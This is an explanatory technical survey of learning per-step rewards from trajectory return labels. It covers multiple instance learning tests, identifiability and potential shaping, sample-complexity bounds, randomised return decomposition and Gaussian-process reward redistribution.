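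Raff and Holt tested whether networks learn the intended rule when the training data also allow a wrong one. They built artificial bags, and each positive bag contained one to four positive instances among irrelevant ones. In training, every negative bag also contained a bait, an irrelevant instance that is very easy to recognise. A network could therefore classify the training bags correctly either by detecting the positive instances or by checking that the bait was absent. The standard assumption allows only the first rule, because the absence of something can never make a bag positive. In the test data, the bait appeared in the positive bags instead. Raff and Holt measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive bag gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every positive bag scores lower than every negative one.

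mi-Net's AUC on the test data was 1.000, and MI-Net's was 0.000. Three other popular networks, all of which combine features before classifying the bag, also scored 0.000, and a fourth learned almost nothing even in training. All of the networks that scored 0.000 had classified the training bags perfectly. Raff and Holt therefore recommend mi-Net as one of two sound starting points for users who need the standard assumption to hold.

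This result does not carry over to the reward version of mi-Net. Raff and Holt's mi-Net takes the maximum of the instance scores, so an extra instance can raise the bag's score but never lower it. A summed reward model, however, can give the bait a large negative score and fall into the trap. A reward model needs negative scores because some steps do make a trajectory worse, but this also allows any harmless step that is common in bad trajectories to get a negative reward.

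Two further tests by Raff and Holt resemble the problem of the key and the door, in that a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance. In the first, which again included a bait, mi-Net reached an AUC of 0.999 in training and 0.000 on the test data. Removing the bait from the test bags did not change the result, and Raff and Holt attribute the failure to overfitting. The second test detects networks that count instances instead of distinguishing the two kinds. Negative bags contained one or two copies of one kind during training, and 35 to 40 copies in the test. mi-Net hardly learned this task, with an AUC of 0.744 in training and 0.496 on the test data. Of the more flexible networks, one based on graphs fell from 0.995 to 0.000, but one based on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, scored 1.000. The same transformer network had failed the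 test of the standard assumption. Raff and Holt warn that passing a test does not prove a method correct, since one older method in their comparison passed the test of the standard assumption even though it ignores that assumption by design.

### Attention weights and additive scores

Many later bag models use attention, where part of the network gives each instance a weight $\alpha_j$ that depends on the whole bag. The weights add up to 1, and the network usually classifies the weighted sum of the instances' features. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) explains why it can be misleading to read the weights as a map of which instances mattered, as users often do. Its example is microscope slides of tissue, where a slide is the bag and small patches of it are the instances. A high weight does not show whether a patch is evidence for or against cancer, or which of several diagnoses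 it supports. A patch with a low weight can still affect the result strongly, because the classifier applied to the weighted sum is nonlinear.

Their remedy is to move the sum to the end. If $s$ is the network that turns features into a score, the bag's score becomes

$$g(X) = \sum_{j=1}^m s(\alpha_j h_j)$$

Each term is one patch's contribution, which can be positive or negative. When there are several diagnoses, the network produces one such score for each. This is the form of a summed reward model, with attention weights added. Javed and colleagues tested the network on three collections of slides, where it had to identify subtypes of lung and kidney cancer and detect the spread of breast cancer. It was about as accurate as the standard attention model or better, and its maps agreed better with regions an expert pathologist had marked.

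Javed and colleagues also claim that each contribution is proportional to the instance's Shapley value. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. The claim is true for a plain sum of memoryless scores, since adding a step always changes the total by that step's score. With attention it is doubtful, because removing one of two equally weighted patches raises the other's weight from 0.5 to 1, which changes its score too. The weights also let the model fit the example of the key and the door, by giving A a score of 0 on its own and 0.5 next to B, but A's score then depends on what else is in the bag.

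Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, reject the Shapley proof for a related reason. According to them, it treats the weighted features as features of the single instance, although the weight depends on the whole bag. They conclude that a network can learn instance labels by pooling instance scores, as mi-Net does, if the instances in a bag are independent. If they are not, only a weighted sum of the scores works, which they call conjunctive pooling. They compared several models on artificial bags made from images of handwritten digits. The table gives the macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally and has a maximum of 1, for one model with attention for each kind of pooling.

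| Pooling | Bag score | Macro-F1, bags | Macro-F1, instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $s(\sum_j \alpha_j h_j)$ | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Additive | $\sum_j s(\alpha_j h_j)$ | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Conjunctive | $\sum_j \alpha_j\, s(h_j)$ | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Of the three models, the attention model labelled bags best but labelled instances much worse than the conjunctive model, so a model that fits bag labels well can still score instances poorly. Conjunctive pooling scores each instance before applying the weights, which may explain its advantage. The additive model did poorly at both tasks, in contrast to Javed and colleagues' results on slides. This comparison did not include mi-Net. In a separate test on bags whose instances interact, mi-Net's macro-F1 for bag labels was only 0.33, while the attention and conjunctive models scored between 0.75 and 0.79.

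The theory is less convincing than the experiments. Jang and Kwon define the error on an instance by comparing the model's prediction with the bag's label rather than the instance's own label. By this definition, a model that calls every instance positive would have zero error on Sabato and Tishby's bags, even though half or more of its answers could be wrong. The proof for mi-Net also replaces the loss on the bag with the sum of the losses on the instances, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The claim that pooling features always makes instance labels unlearnable is hard to reconcile with MI-Net under mean pooling, which averages instance scores before its sigmoid.

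Jang and Kwon's central condition is that a model must not use information from outside an instance to score it in ways that the instance's own features would not allow. *LadderMIL* (2025) adopts this condition. The condition would also exclude recurrent reward models, even for tasks in which the true reward of a step depends on earlier steps. Whether such a model is right to use earlier steps depends on how the judge arrived at the labels, which the condition leaves out.

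## What return labels reveal about single steps

Each return label gives one equation for the unknown step rewards. With the count matrix $D$ from the least-squares formula, the equations for AAB, ABC and BCC are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}r_A\\r_B\\r_C\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\\-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of the matrix is the average of the other two, so only two rows are independent (the matrix has rank 2) and the three equations don't have a unique solution for the three rewards. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the rewards leaves all three returns unchanged. In AAB, for instance, adding (1, −2, 1) raises the reward for each A by 1 and lowers the reward for B by 2, so the changes cancel.

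This happens because every trajectory contains exactly one B. Raising the reward of every step by 1 adds 3 to each return, and lowering B's reward by 3 cancels this increase.

Every exact fit therefore has the form (2 + c, −2c, −1 + c). The true rewards have c = 0, and gradient descent settled near c = −1/6. With c = 1, the rewards are (3, −2, 0), which fit the labels perfectly but rank C above B. An agent trained on these rewards would expect a return of −6 from BBB and 0 from CCC, so it would choose CCC over BBB. The true returns are 0 for BBB and −3 for CCC.

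Some conclusions hold for every solution. Subtracting the equation for ABC from the one for AAB gives $r_A - r_C = 3$, so A is worth 3 more than C. The labels determine the return of a new trajectory whenever its row of counts is a weighted sum of rows already in the matrix. They don't determine the return of BBB, because its row, (0, 3, 0), is not a weighted sum of the three rows.

One more trajectory can remove the ambiguity. If the judge gives AAA a return of 6, A must be worth 2. The return for AAB then implies that B is worth 0, and the return for ABC implies that C is worth −1. Any other three-step trajectory that doesn't contain exactly one B, such as BBB or AAC, would have worked equally well.

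### The need for varied trajectories

In general, the step rewards are identifiable if the rank of the count matrix equals the number of kinds of step. This requires at least as many trajectories as kinds of step, and the trajectories must combine the steps in different proportions. A thousand more three-step trajectories with exactly one B each would not resolve the ambiguity. For the robot that grasps and lifts exactly once in every episode, the labels determine only the sum of the two rewards. Adding a few episodes in which the robot grasps the object but never lifts it would make it possible to determine each reward.

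In large tasks there are far more distinct steps than labelled trajectories, so the matrix can't reach full rank. A reward model can still produce sensible values for steps it has never seen, because it assumes that similar steps have similar rewards. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of ten measurements, such as speed and energy use, ten suitably varied trajectories are enough to find the ten weights. But this works only if the assumed form is right. When several reward functions of that form fit equally well, the result also depends on the training method and any penalty on the rewards.

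### Terms that cancel along the trajectory

Some ambiguity remains even with an exact label for every trajectory that can possibly occur. Suppose the step reward may depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the current state and action. Pick any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory, each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the end points remain:

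$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Adding the change in potential to each step's reward doesn't change the return if the potential is the same at the start and the end. For example, suppose a delivery robot drives over a hill, and the potential is 5 on the hill and 0 everywhere else. This adds 5 to the reward for the step up and subtracts 5 from the reward for the step down. Return labels can't reveal this, however many routes the robot tries. If the state and action together determine the next state, a memoryless reward can contain such terms too.

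In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study environments with finitely many states and discounted returns. They prove that the exact returns of all possible trajectories determine the reward function, except for the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach and a potential term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ is zero in every initial and terminal state. The ambiguity grows only slightly if the judge's scale is also unknown. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that multiplying all returns by a positive number and adding a constant corresponds exactly to rescaling the step rewards and adding a potential term.

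A hidden potential does not harm an agent that maximises the same return. It leaves the return of every complete trajectory unchanged, so every policy keeps its value and the best policy is the same. The false rewards (3, −2, 0) can mislead the agent because they preserve only the returns of the three labelled trajectories and change the return of BBB, which the agent can choose.

The potential can do harm if the agent's return differs from the one that the judge scored. Suppose the reward model predicts undiscounted sums, but the agent trains with a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot waits on the hill for 100 steps, it collects 5 on the way up and loses only 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1.83 on the way down, for a net gain of 3.17 instead of zero. If a time limit ends the episode while the robot is on the hill, it keeps the whole 5. Potentials also mislead people who inspect the step rewards to find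 good actions, because driving up the hill appears valuable when it is not.

A reward model can fail in a new environment because the labels never constrained the rewards for transitions that were impossible during training. If a model learned in a simulator is used on a real robot, and the robot can do something the simulated one could not, the reward for it may be anything. Potentials are safe to carry over, because they preserve the best policies in any environment, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999.

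Labels on trajectory fragments can reveal a potential, because a fragment may start in a state where the potential is low and end in one where it is high. Skalse and colleagues show that, under a standard model of human error, comparisons between arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible transition.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Potentials also help to explain which substitutes for the true step rewards are safe. Suppose a program can restart the task from any point and observe how it ends. It can then estimate the Q-value of a step, written $Q^\mu(s,a)$, which is the expected return from that step onwards if the agent follows some policy $\mu$ afterwards. The value $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected return from the state before the agent has chosen an action, and the difference between the two is the advantage:

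$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^\mu(s')\big] - V^\mu(s)$$

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a potential term, averaged over next states, with $V^\mu$ as the potential. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a policy that maximises the sum of advantages is also optimal for the true reward, whichever policy $\mu$ is used to estimate the advantages.

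Q-values lack the subtracted term, so their sum counts later rewards several times. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 on the first step and nothing on the second, while another gives nothing on the first and 0.9 on the second. The first route is better, but its Q-values add up to 1 + 0 = 1, while those of the second add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values therefore takes the worse route. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which this mistake loses at least a third of the largest possible return, and they note that training language models on estimated Q-values is common.

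Neither kind of score is safe to use in a new environment if the true reward depends on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that data of this kind do not constrain the average reward for a step at all wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities.

### How accurate the estimates are

Real labels contain noise, so a count matrix with full rank is not enough for accurate rewards. Efroni and colleagues calculate how far the least-squares estimate can be from the truth. They assume a finite number $k$ of state-action pairs and episodes of $T$ steps. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, is random and independent of the others, and has an average that depends only on the state and the action. The label is the exact sum of these random rewards. Let $N$ be the number of labelled trajectories and $\Lambda = D^\top D + \lambda I$ the matrix that the estimator inverts.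 Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta/10$ for any chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sqrt{(\hat r - r)^\top \Lambda\,(\hat r - r)} \;\le\; \beta, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\tfrac14\,kT\log\frac{1+NT^2/\lambda}{\delta/10}} + \sqrt{\lambda k}$$

The bound allows a large error in directions that the data hardly measure and only a small one in directions that they measure often. It also limits the error in the predicted return of any trajectory. If $c$ is the trajectory's list of step counts, then

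$$\big|\,c\cdot\hat r - c\cdot r\,\big| \;\le\; \beta\,\sqrt{c^\top \Lambda^{-1} c}$$

The square root measures how unfamiliar the trajectory's mixture of steps is. The table gives its value for four trajectories when $\lambda = 1$ and the labelled data are AAB, ABC and BCC.

| Trajectory | One label each | 100 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| ABC | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| AAA | 1.64 | 1.23 |
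| BBB | 2.51 | 2.45 |

With a hundred times as much data, the uncertainty about AAB and ABC nearly disappears, but the uncertainty about BBB hardly changes. Adding a single label for AAA to the larger data set reduces the uncertainty about BBB from 2.45 to 1.56.

An agent that collects its own data can use these numbers to decide what to try next. Efroni and colleagues treat this as a linear bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a vector and sees a noisy version of its product with a hidden vector. The hidden vector is the list of step rewards. If the transition probabilities are known, choosing a policy $\pi$ amounts to choosing its expected step counts $c_\pi$, and the return label is a noisy version of $c_\pi \cdot r$. A standard bandit algorithm called OFUL then picks the policy with the largest value of

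$$c_\pi\cdot\hat r + \beta\,\sqrt{c_\pi^\top\Lambda^{-1}c_\pi}$$

which is the most optimistic return that the bound allows. With one label each for AAB, ABC and BCC and $\lambda = 1$, the estimated rewards are 1.5, 0.3 and −0.9. For $\beta = 1$, AAA gets 4.5 + 1.64 = 6.14, while the best of the labelled trajectories, AAB, gets 3.3 + 0.84 = 4.14. The agent would therefore try AAA next, which is one of the trajectories that remove the ambiguity. If $\beta$ were above about 4.2, it would try BBB instead, which also removes it.

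The regret of this method grows at most as $kT\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best possible regret for a learner that sees every step reward is of order $T\sqrt{kN}$. The bound for return labels is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, which is ten in a task with 100 state-action pairs. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether this gap is unavoidable.

Finding the most optimistic policy is also computationally hard in general. A practical alternative, Thompson sampling, adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise in the uncertain directions, and then plans as if these noisy rewards were the true ones. This raises the regret bound by another factor of $\sqrt{k}$. If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound grows further by the square root of $T$ times the number of states. But errors in the learned transitions don't distort the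 reward estimates, because the estimator uses the steps that occurred instead of the expected counts.

### When trajectory labels cost little more

Often the agent can't collect trajectories beyond those already labelled. The reward model is then used to evaluate policies that behave differently from the one that produced the data. This looks risky because errors on single steps can cancel in every labelled trajectory. For example, a model might overrate the first half of each trajectory by 5 and underrate the second half by 5. If a new policy combined steps that the model overrates, its predicted return would be far too high.

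One safeguard is to require that the data contain every trajectory of the new policy often enough, but this is usually impossible. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random, the new policy always takes the first, and the actions don't affect which states come next. In an episode of 20 steps, the new policy's trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, although each single step is only twice as likely.

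Jia and colleagues prove that the ratio for single steps is the one that matters. Let $C$ be the largest such ratio over all state-action pairs, and let $\mathcal R$ be a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the least-squares fit misjudges the expected return of the new policy by at most about

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

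with probability at least $1-\delta$. A program can therefore fit a reward model to half of the data, use it to fill in step rewards for the other half, and give the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. Compared with true step labels, the cost grows only by some power of the episode length.

In these environments, what happens after a state does not depend on how the agent got there, and the proof relies on this. Suppose the old policy often visits some state in the middle of an episode. If the model's total error before that state varied between visits, the error after it would have to vary in the opposite way to keep the whole return accurate. It can't, because the later steps are independent of the earlier ones once the state is known. The error up to a state must therefore be nearly the same each time, which makes it a function of the state. The model's errors on single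 steps are then differences of a potential, so they also cancel in the new policy's trajectories.

This argument requires a data-collecting policy that does not depend on earlier steps. AAB, ABC and BCC don't look like data from such a policy. If the agent picked at random from all three kinds of step each time, it would sometimes produce AAA or BBB, and the ambiguity would disappear. Selecting the data so that every trajectory has one B breaks the independence the proof relies on.

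The filled-in rewards stay fixed while the agent trains, so the agent may move towards policies that the model overrates. The data must therefore cover every policy the agent might end up with, although Jia and colleagues describe a pessimistic variant that needs good coverage only of the best policy. The result also helps little when the state includes the whole history, as it does for a language model whose state is all the text so far. The last state-action pair then contains the entire trajectory, so the two ratios are essentially the same.

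Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data return labels require. They let each step reward lie between 0 and 1, so returns range from 0 to $T$, the episode length. With well-covered data, their algorithm needs about $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If the tolerated error grows in proportion to the episode length, doubling the length requires four times as many trajectories. By their account, learning from return labels takes more trajectories than learning from step labels by a factor of $T$. This extra factor remains in a task with only two actions and deterministic transitions, so it comes from combining all the rewards into one noisy number.

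A similar result holds for agents that collect their own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\,T^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when returns lie between 0 and 1, with an additional factor for the complexity of the models. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if one fixed collection of steps could represent the behaviour of all policies reasonably well. The number of episodes is within a factor of about $T$ of what a comparable algorithm needs with step labels.

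### When trajectory labels cost far more

An agent that learns from return labels can fail simply because it fits a reward model first and then acts as if the model were correct. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step task. The first step gives the same reward whatever the agent does, and on the second step the agent chooses between two actions. The agent considers two possible reward functions.

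| Reward function | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Return with action 1 | Return with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner starts with the false function, it chooses action 2 and observes a return of 0.39, as predicted. Every further episode confirms the prediction, so the learner never tries action 1, which is better. The loss is only 0.01 per episode, but it continues however many episodes the learner observes. A label on the first step would have shown immediately that the function was false.

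Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward function and the estimated values together, with a bonus for high values. The true function fits the observed returns equally well and allows a return of 0.40, so the algorithm tries action 1. It also runs episodes in which the agent follows its current policy for some steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. This adds variety to the data.

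Better exploration doesn't always help. In a second construction by Chen and colleagues, there are again only two steps, and the agent must find a hidden direction $v$ in a space with $d$ dimensions. Its first action is to pick a direction $a$ from a long list, and the two step rewards are

$$R_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(a\cdot v - b,\,0) + a\cdot v + 1\big], \qquad R_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - a\cdot v\big]$$

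The product $a \cdot v$ is larger the closer the choice $a$ is to the hidden direction $v$, but it exceeds the threshold $b$ only when $a = v$. With step labels, the agent can tell from the second reward how close each guess was, so about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. When the agent sees only the sum of the rewards, the two $a \cdot v$ terms cancel, and every wrong guess has the same expected return of 2/3. The agent can then only try the directions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 100$, there can be more than 600 million directions.

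This is consistent with the favourable bound, which is too large to be useful here because the task's coverability equals the number of directions on the list. Step labels let a learner exploit a simple pattern in the rewards and skip most of the list, but summing the rewards can destroy that pattern. The pattern remains if each step reward is a weighted sum of known features, because the return is then a weighted sum of the same kind.

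Learning can require many yes-or-no labels for a different reason. In a common model, the probability of a yes is the sigmoid of the total reward, and the sigmoid is nearly flat for large totals. Raising the total from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 10 to 11 increases it only from 99.995% to 99.998%, and detecting such a small change takes a very large number of labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* proves that the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the largest total reward that a labelled segment can have. Using more, shorter segments speeds up learning from these labels because shorter segments have smaller totals.

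The number of trajectories needed also grows exponentially with their length if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds. The label is then the product of the step rewards, each 0 or 1. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, one of them right, and actions are chosen at random. About one trajectory in a million succeeds. The rest are labeled 0, whether they contain one mistake or twenty. With step labels, a handful of trajectories would usually show the right action at every step. Ren and Xie prove that, with outcome labels alone, any method that learns from a fixed data set may need on the order of $2^T$ trajectories, even if the data cover every step well.

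## How training chooses among step rewards that fit equally well

The labels on AAB, ABC and BCC don't supply enough independent equations to determine the step rewards, so all rewards of the form (2 + c, −2c, −1 + c) fit them. Training still has to return one set of rewards, and which one it returns depends on a penalty in the loss, the starting point of gradient descent, or an assumption about which steps resemble each other. The choice matters because some exact fits, as Ren and colleagues warn, are of little use for training an agent.

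### Penalties on the size of the rewards

The least-squares formula already contains such a penalty, since its λ adds λ times the sum of squared rewards to the total squared error. With λ = 1, the estimates for A, B and C were 1.5, 0.3 and −0.9, which miss the labels slightly. As λ shrinks towards zero, the estimates approach the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. In the example, that sum is

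$$(2+c)^2+(-2c)^2+(-1+c)^2 = 6c^2+2c+5$$

which is smallest at c = −1/6. The rewards are then about (1.83, 0.33, −1.17), the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent from zero ends at the same place without any penalty. Each update adds a multiple of some trajectory's step counts to the rewards, and such updates can't move the rewards in the ambiguous direction (1, −2, 1).

These estimates rank the three steps correctly, but only by luck. If the true rewards had been (3, −2, 0), training would have produced the same estimates and put B above C, although B would have been the worst step.

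A squared penalty spreads credit across steps, because one reward of 10 adds 100 to the penalty while ten rewards of 1 add only 10 in total. This suits tasks in which many steps contribute a little. If a few steps matter and the rest are worth nothing, a penalty on absolute values (the lasso) is a better match. In the example, the lasso minimises |2 + c| + |2c| + |c − 1|, which is smallest at c = 0, so it selects the true rewards exactly. This works because B's true reward is zero. But if a grasp and a lift always occur together and are worth 1 in total, the lasso can't determine how to split the reward between them, because every split into two non-negative parts has the same absolute sum.

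In a neural network, the penalty usually applies to the weights instead of the rewards. The rewards that training selects then depend on the network's design, and there is no simple formula for them.

### Predicting the return from a sample of steps

Randomised return decomposition, the method of Ren and colleagues, has a different penalty built into it. Its original purpose was to save computation. The program picks $K$ of the trajectory's $T$ steps at random, adds up their scores and scales the total by $T/K$. If $I$ is the set of sampled steps, the estimated return is

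$$Z_I = \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

and the loss is the average of $(y - Z_I)^2$ over trajectories and samples. Each step has the same chance of entering the sample, so the average of $Z_I$ over all possible samples is the full sum $\hat G_\theta(\tau)$. To see what the sampling does to the loss, split the error into two parts:

$$y - Z_I = \big(y-\hat G_\theta(\tau)\big) + \big(\hat G_\theta(\tau)-Z_I\big)$$

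Squaring gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The first part is the same for every sample and the second averages to zero, so the product disappears on average. What remains is

$$\mathbb E_I\big[(y-Z_I)^2\big] = \big(y-\hat G_\theta(\tau)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_I(Z_I)$$

The expected loss is therefore the full loss plus the variance of the estimate. For sampling without repetition, that variance is

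$$\operatorname{Var}_I(Z_I) = T^2\, v_\tau\cdot\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)$$

where $v_\tau$ is the variance of the step rewards within the trajectory. The method thus penalises uneven rewards, and a smaller $K$ makes the penalty heavier.

The table shows this calculation for AAB, using the true rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B. The full sum equals the label, 4, so the whole loss comes from the penalty.

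| K | Possible samples | Estimated returns | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, B | 6, 6, 0 | 8 |
| 2 | AA, AB, AB | 6, 3, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | AAB | 4 | 0 |

An even split of 4/3 per step would give an estimate of 4 for every sample, so its penalty would be zero. The false rewards (3, −2, 3) also add up to 4, but their penalty would be 50 for K = 1 and 12.5 for K = 2. The penalty usefully steers training away from large rewards that cancel each other, but it also penalizes the true rewards more than an even split.

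The model can't split every label evenly, because B has to have the same reward in all three trajectories. Minimising the loss over all three gives a compromise:

| K | A | B | C | Predicted return of AAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.33 | −0.81 | 3.29 |
| 3, starting from zero | 1.83 | 0.33 | −1.17 | 4.00 |
| True values | 2 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Ren and colleagues describe K as moving the method between two extremes. With K = 3, the method is full decomposition and fits the labels exactly. With K = 1, it is uniform redistribution, and each step's reward is an average of return per step. The rewards in the first row are the same as those from Bewley and colleagues' even split.

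The compromise remains however much data there is, because each new trajectory adds its own variance term to the penalty. A penalty with a fixed λ, by contrast, matters less as trajectories accumulate. Whenever K is smaller than T, the method can therefore underestimate the differences between steps, even with unlimited noiseless labels.

### Giving every step the same credit

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) used uniform redistribution before Ren and colleagues generalised it. The paper rescales the returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then defines a step's reward as the average rescaled return of the past trajectories that contain it. The labels 4, 1 and −2 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so A gets 0.75, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.25. These rewards don't add up to the return, but they put the steps in the right order.

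The method needs no reward network. In tasks where steps rarely recur, the program stores each step with the return of its trajectory and uses that return as the step's reward. The agent's value network then averages these rewards, because it gives similar steps similar values. Gangwani and colleagues call this credit assignment non-committal and consider it natural when nothing is known about the task.

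However, a step's average also reflects whatever else tends to happen in the same trajectories. Take a task with two choices, first between X and Y, then between P and Q. X is worth 2, Y and Q are worth 0, and P is worth −1. The agent has so far mostly combined X with P and Y with Q:

| Trajectory | Return | Number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| XP | 1 | 9 |
| XQ | 2 | 1 |
| YP | −1 | 1 |
| YQ | 0 | 9 |

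The average return is 0.8 for trajectories with P and 0.2 for those with Q. Uniform redistribution therefore gives P a higher reward than Q, although replacing P with Q always raises the return by 1. P's average is high because of X. A least-squares fit of the full sum to the same 20 episodes would give the correct difference.

Gangwani and colleagues keep updating the averages as the agent collects new episodes, which can correct the mistake. The agent will now mostly start with X. If its next 100 episodes consist of 80 XP and 20 XQ, the average rises to 0.98 for P and to 1.4 for Q, so the order is right again. But this only works if the agent still tries Q sometimes. Gangwani and colleagues compare their procedure to the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly selects the best members of a population of policies, and leave a proof of convergence to later work.

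In one example, an agent moves on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and receives a reward only at the end of the episode, based on its distance to the goal. Over 15,000 episodes, the learned step rewards became sensible along the diagonal from the start to the goal. They remained imprecise in the far corners, where the agent had no need to go.

### Tests on simulated robots and Atari games

Ren and colleagues tested their method on MuJoCo, a simulator whose standard tasks include making robots run, hop and swim. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the agent received the sum of the usual step rewards only at the end. Each sample for the reward model contained 64 steps. All variants of the method trained the agent with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can reuse old experience.

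Ren and colleagues compared randomised return decomposition with baselines including uniform redistribution; RUDDER, which derives step rewards from changes in a predicted return; GASIL, which rewards an agent for resembling its own best episodes; and LIRPG, which adjusts an additional learned reward so that training on it raises the real return. Over 30 runs per task, randomised return decomposition generally learned faster and ended with better policies than these baselines. The size of the advantage is hard to state because the paper reports learning curves without a table of final scores. Gangwani and colleagues had used different agent settings for uniform redistribution, so Ren and colleagues also reran it with the settings they used for their own method. This improved its results in some tasks, but it still did worse overall.

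The method beat all the baselines in three of four Atari games, with five runs per game and samples of 32 steps. Episodes in these games can be much longer, exceeding 20,000 steps in Pong. Uniform redistribution did best in the fourth, Road Runner, perhaps because it doesn't have to train a reward network on images.

To test whether the variance penalty helps, Ren and colleagues built a variant that removes it by subtracting an estimate of the variance from each sample's loss. The variant did worse in most of the robot tasks, and they conclude that the penalty is a useful form of regularisation. But the correction also adds noise, which could also explain the worse results. For AAB with K = 2, the corrected loss is 4 for the sample AA and −2 for each of the two samples AB. The average is zero, the correct value, but the losses of single samples differ more than they did before the correction.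 Ren and colleagues also mention that the penalty may reduce the noise in the gradient.

They also varied K, testing 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Relatively large values generally did better, but only marginally in most tasks. The benefit was clear only in HalfCheetah, a running task that never ends early and therefore has the longest episodes on average. Every setting used 256 steps per batch, so a batch covered four trajectories at K = 64 and only two at K = 128. Increasing K therefore reduced the penalty but also the number of labels per update.

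### Gaussian processes and similar steps

The minimum-norm solution has a statistical interpretation. Before seeing any labels, assume that each step reward comes independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squares is then the most probable one. A Gaussian process replaces independence with similarity. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the rewards of two steps are correlated. A common kernel is

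$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two state-action pairs, $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of a single reward and $\ell$ is the length scale. Steps at a distance of $\ell$ have a correlation of 0.61, and steps three times as far apart have almost none. The distance is between states and actions, not between moments in time, but the successive states of a robot are usually close together.

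If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of these covariances and the labels are exact, the most probable rewards are the exact fit with the smallest value of $r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r$. Suppose B and C have a correlation of 0.9, A is uncorrelated with both, and all three have the same variance. The labels on AAB, ABC and BCC then give rewards of about (2.28, −0.55, −0.72) for A, B and C. This estimate is much better than the minimum-norm solution if B and C really are worth nearly the same, but it is misleading when their true rewards are 0 and −1, because it shrinks a difference of 1 to 0.17. A grasp that holds and one that slips may differ by a few millimetres, and a kernel with a long length scale would shrink the difference between their rewards in the same way.

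*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent* used a Gaussian process to infer immediate rewards from delayed ones as early as 2019. It tested the method on a grid world and eight Atari games. In seven of these nine environments, agents trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as agents trained on the real immediate rewards, and significantly better than agents trained on the delayed ones.

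A more recent method fits the sum with a different loss. In its first version, Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, gave each step reward its own probability distribution, with parameters that depend on the state and action. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, connect the steps through a kernel. A neural network predicts the average reward $\mu_\theta$ of each step, and the agent later trains on these averages. To get a target for step $i$, the program subtracts the predictions for all the other steps from the return label:

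$$\tilde r_i = y - \sum_{t\neq i}\mu_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

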